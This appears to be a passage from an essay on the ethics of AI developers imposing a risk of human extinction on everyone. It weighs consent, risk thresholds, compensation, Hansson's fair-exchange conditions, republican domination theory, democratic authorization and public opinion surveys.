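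Anyone who vetoes a new technology also decides for other people. If Ben needs the technology to survive, one healthy person's refusal means he will die, and he hasn't agreed to that. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström concedes that requiring literally everyone's consent to superintelligence would amount to a ban, which "even I might say is a bit much".

### Small risks and compensation

Philosophers who believe in a right not to be put at risk have two standard answers to the stalemate. The first is that the right covers only risks above some threshold, and the second is that people may sometimes infringe the right but must then pay compensation. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the stalemate seems fatal to such a right unless someone can say where the threshold lies.

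The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could set a minimum probability below which imposing a risk on someone is permissible. In a passage that Hansson quotes, Nozick considers a tradition that treats stealing even a pin as a violation of someone's rights. He observes that this tradition sets no minimum size for harms that are certain to occur. It therefore seems to have no basis for setting a minimum probability either.

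When everyone shares a risk, we also have to decide whether to set the threshold for each person or for the total number of deaths. British radiation rules show how much this matters. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the rules require operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it is below one in a million (10⁻⁶) a year. An accident at such a site might kill about five people. By this argument, a policy that rejects a risk above 10⁻⁶ a year of killing five people should, to be consistent, be even less willing to accept a risk above 10⁻¹⁵ a year of killing everyone.

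For any one person, though, a one-in-a-million chance of dying is the same whether five people die or 8 billion. A threshold based on individual rights would therefore allow a risk of extinction a billion times as high as one based on the death toll. Both thresholds are far below the risks that some AI researchers report. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade, which is lower than Hubinger's estimate, is about 1% a year, or ten thousand times the radiation limit for an individual.

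After a catastrophe that kills everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A developer could pay people in advance for bearing the risk. This would make the gamble better for them, but they haven't agreed to it if they can't refuse. People who are afraid of flying can stay off planes, but nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction. Häggström cites Hansson's view that an arrangement without a right to opt out doesn't deserve to be called informed consent.

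### What people would have agreed to

If asking everyone is impractical, we might ask what people would agree to under suitable conditions. In *Contractualism and risk imposition*, Lenman (2008) examines whether contractualism can explain why we can reasonably accept a risk of harms that nobody may impose on us directly. For example, we accept a small danger from careful drivers, although no driver may run someone over to save time. But Lenman finds it difficult to say what "directly" means, because the traditional view that intending a harm is morally different from merely foreseeing it is hard to defend. The problem matters for AI because developers don't intend to kill everyone, but that may not excuse them, just as few people would excuse drunk drivers for killing pedestrians unintentionally.

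Hansson doubts that people would reach agreement, because they use different rules for deciding under risk. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise extends each person's remaining life from 40 years to 60. Someone who maximises expected years accepts, because 0.9 × 60 is 54, which is more than 40. Someone who follows the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case, refuses however small the risk, because the worst case is immediate death. Hansson adds that if everyone used the same rule, the rule would settle the question and the agreement would add little.

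People also differ in how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. His own is 2%, because he thinks humanity faces many other dangers that AI may save us from. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

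People who disagree about the dangers of skiing can each choose how much to ski. With a shared risk, whoever sets the level sets it for everyone, and setting it above the lowest Faust parameter in the population overrides somebody's preference. *Support for AI Development* (2024) provides some evidence that people's views on AI vary with their attitudes to risk. Respondents rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and each extra point was associated with a 0.203-point increase in their stated support for further development of AI.

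Even if we knew what people would agree to, that would be a poor substitute for asking them. A surgeon may rely on what an unconscious patient would want if she can't ask him, but not if she could wake him up. Most of the people an AI catastrophe might kill in the next decade are alive now and could answer for themselves.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson wants a justification that applies to each person, though he doesn't make either kind of consent his test. He starts from a right not to have others expose us to risk and asks when other considerations override it. He considers five conditions, each meant to correct a problem with the one before.

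| You may expose a person to a risk only if … | Problem |
|---|---|
| 1. a greater benefit to someone outweighs it | One person can bear the risk for another's gain |
| 2. a greater benefit to her outweighs it | Would stop nearly all car traffic |
| 3. as in 2, or several people face the same risk in a system that benefits her on balance | Doesn't allow people to exchange different risks |
| 4. it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | Allows a system that barely benefits a lower class of workers in dangerous jobs |
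| 5. as in 4, and the system is equitable | Hansson's own proposal |

Under the third condition, I accept the danger from your driving in return for permission to drive myself. The fourth allows less direct exchanges. I may live near a dangerous factory that makes something you use, while you live near one that makes something I use. Under the fifth, a defender of a risk must give sufficient reasons for exposing each particular person to it, not just show that its total advantages outweigh its total disadvantages.

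A risk of extinction doesn't pass this test just because everyone bears it. In the earlier example of a launch that adds 20 years to each life, a 30% risk wouldn't benefit someone with 60 years left. A 5% risk would benefit both young and old, and could satisfy the fourth condition. Whether it satisfied the fifth would depend on how fairly people shared the gains.

The comparison with driving also fails because society can't let everyone create a risk of extinction. A rule that lets you endanger me by driving also lets me endanger you, and the combined risk is tolerable. But if a hundred companies were each allowed to create an independent 1% risk of extinction, and all of them did, the total risk would be 63%. In practice, a few organisations impose the risk on everyone else, who impose no similar risk in return.

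Hansson calls his condition preliminary and doesn't specify how widely to draw the relevant system. A developer could argue that it is technology as a whole, which has made most people better off. But the owner of any reckless factory could make the same argument, citing the benefits of unrelated technology such as vaccines.

The condition would also allow a wise dictator to run an equitable system of risks that benefited everyone without consulting anybody, which Ben originally objected to.

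### Living at someone else's mercy

Maheshwari and Nyholm's *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022) addresses this problem with an idea from republican political theory. Republicans in this sense hold that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could change his mind at any time. They call subjection to this kind of power domination. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Maheshwari and Nyholm count power as arbitrary when people can use it at will and with impunity.

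Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss a case from Chandler, Arizona, where companies tested self-driving cars on public roads. A car nearly hit a resident's ten-year-old son, and the resident's wife complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Maheshwari and Nyholm identify three features of such cases. The companies had power that the residents lacked, the residents' safety depended on what the companies did, and no procedure required anyone to consult the residents or gave them control over the tests.

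This complaint stands even if nobody gets hurt and harm is unlikely, because a master who is unlikely to use his power still has it. The account is therefore useful in disputes about AI, where people disagree widely about the odds of harm. A shared risk of extinction fits it well, since nobody can move out of range and nobody would be left afterwards to hold the developers responsible. But governments can pass laws before a launch and courts can enforce them, so how far developers dominate everyone else depends on how well these institutions restrain them.

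The account may seem to condemn too much, since people who throw a frisbee in a park also put strangers at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination is only one reason against imposing a risk, and that the benefits of ordinary activities often outweigh that reason. Developers could then claim that the benefits of AI outweigh it too. Maheshwari and Nyholm deny that pointing to future benefits could answer the complaint in Chandler, but they offer no way to weigh benefits against domination.

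They can give a better answer, because they hold that power can be more or less arbitrary. Licences, speed limits and courts restrain drivers, and voters can change the rules. The residents of Chandler had much less control over the companies.

Maheshwari and Nyholm would add to Hansson's condition a requirement that the system of risk-taking not involve domination. They suggest giving people a role in decisions about the risks they face, so they can contest a risk and hold those who impose it to account. Money isn't enough, because people can accept it and remain just as dependent as before.

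### Developers who would die too

People who build dangerous AI could say that they treat everyone fairly because they run the same risk themselves. This answers one serious charge, that they are shifting the danger onto other people. Hansson describes a polluting industry in Sweden that benefits the whole country, while all the damage to health falls on the people who live nearby. The owners of such a factory can live somewhere else, but AI developers could not escape a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

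Sharing a risk doesn't give developers the authority to impose it. In Häggström's example, a taxi driver would die in a crash along with his passengers, but he still has to ask them before taking the risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm consider two reckless drunk drivers who expose each other to the same danger. They argue that each dominates the other, though they are equals, because each takes power over the other's life. Developers and the public lack even this equality. They face the same danger, but developers can help decide whether to continue, and most people can't.

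Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They reported that this was very unlikely but recommended further work, and the test went ahead. The people in charge would have died with everyone else, but that didn't give them permission to take the risk on the world's behalf.

The argument also fails if the gains are unequal. The taxi passengers would all have arrived five minutes earlier. Anthropic's shareholders, by contrast, would die with everyone else if AI killed everyone, but if all went well, they would have wealth that most people would not. Axios reported in September 2026 that the company was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Under Hansson's fifth condition, an equal share of the danger doesn't make up for an unfair share of the benefits.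 A company could distribute its gains more widely, but it would still have made the decision alone.

Developers might not see human extinction as the loss that other people do. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that many influential people at AI companies lean towards a form of utilitarianism that could favour replacing humans with happier AIs. If someone held that view, the fact that they would die too should not reassure anyone.

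The evidence that some people in AI would accept human extinction is weak. The commentary relies largely on personal connections and on an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior to humans. It concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. But its conclusion that a small group shouldn't gamble with everyone's future doesn't depend on what the group believes, since even a slave whose master shares his values can object to someone else deciding for him.

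### Who could give permission

If unanimous consent is too much to ask and the developers' own consent is too little, the obvious alternative is a public decision. Häggström argues that AI companies need democratic consent, which would take well-informed voters and election campaigns centred on AI risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom for leaving consent out of his paper, and thinks this suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". Bostrom could fairly reply that his model is about when a launch would benefit people, not who may decide, but then the model doesn't show that anyone may launch.

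A majority vote would give people an equal say without giving each of them a veto, but it wouldn't answer every complaint. In the earlier example of three people with 5, 40 and 60 years left, the first two would gain from a launch at a 30% risk and could outvote the third. She would have had a say, but she would still lose four expected years without having agreed to it. Children and people in countries without free elections might have no vote.

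Voters would also have to decide how much total risk to accept. Häggström warns that someone who thinks 2% is an acceptable risk for GPT-5 would presumably accept the same risk for GPT-6, and for each new model from other companies. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of survival would fall below one half after 35 releases.

Governments may have a duty to act even without a vote. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They rely partly on the precautionary principle, which they argue is a general principle of international law. Under this principle, states shouldn't delay measures against serious and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to take active steps to protect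 people. They conclude that states must reduce the risk of extinction from AI even though experts disagree about its size. In their view, existing laws such as the European Union's AI Act don't directly address this risk.

This argument would extend a person's complaint against developers to governments. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal content of the precautionary principle is still disputed. A duty to reduce a risk also does not specify how much of it may remain. If only the countries with leading AI companies regulated those companies, people elsewhere would depend on governments they cannot vote out.

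In September 2026, the question of who may take the risk became a public controversy. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post with over 110 million views. Hubinger publicly backed him and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios compared this to Boeing's head of safety warning passengers of a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Unlike people exposed to the risk from AI, those passengers could refuse to board. Axios also noted that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That may be so, but being uncertain about a risk doesn't give anyone more right to impose it on others.

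Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends continued AI development in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Häggström, who criticises the essay, says Amodei describes many ways AI could go wrong but insists on pushing ahead with its capabilities. Amodei is sceptical of theoretical arguments that AI will inevitably destroy humanity, because the behaviour of AI systems has repeatedly proved hard to predict from first principles. If he is right, the risk may be lower than his critics think, which would weaken complaints about its size but wouldn't explain why his judgement should settle the matter for everyone else.

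A company could also argue that stopping alone would achieve little because its rivals would continue. This is a better defence of the individual company, but the complaint then applies to the companies as a group and to the governments that could restrain them all. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed restraining them with a ban on superintelligence.

### What surveys ask

Surveys can't authorise a risk, but they could show whether people would be willing to accept it. Many measure something else, such as how likely people think extinction is. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters held between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. Voters may not care, as the title says, or they may see nothing they can do about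 the danger, in which case leaving AI off their list doesn't mean they accept the risk.

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens between 31 March and 2 April how they felt about advances in AI, and let them choose several answers. Of the respondents, 54% said they were cautious, 47% concerned and 38% sceptical. Someone who is cautious might accept a small risk of extinction or none at all.

The questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes closer to the issue of authority by asking whether companies, national governments or international bodies and treaties should manage most of the risk. It also asks how likely AI is to cause extinction in the next decade or two, and then whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Keeping the question of pace separate from the question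 of who manages the risk is useful because a person could favour rapid progress and still think that companies shouldn't decide.

The web page *Should we build ASI* (artificial superintelligence) describes a global vote on a technology with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of killing everyone. In the utopia, people can live as long as they want and are all richer than the richest person alive today. The technology "only gets built if the majority of people vote yes". Everyone in this scenario gets a vote and a large share of the gains, so someone could vote yes and still object if a company took the same risk without asking and kept most of the profits.

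Consent also has to be informed. The Existential Risk Observatory measures awareness of the risk from AI by asking people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts them as aware if they mention AI or a similar term, such as robots or computers. This method probably misses some people who have heard of the danger but consider three others more likely. But if people don't think of AI when asked about extinction, their use of AI products is poor evidence that they have agreed to the risk.
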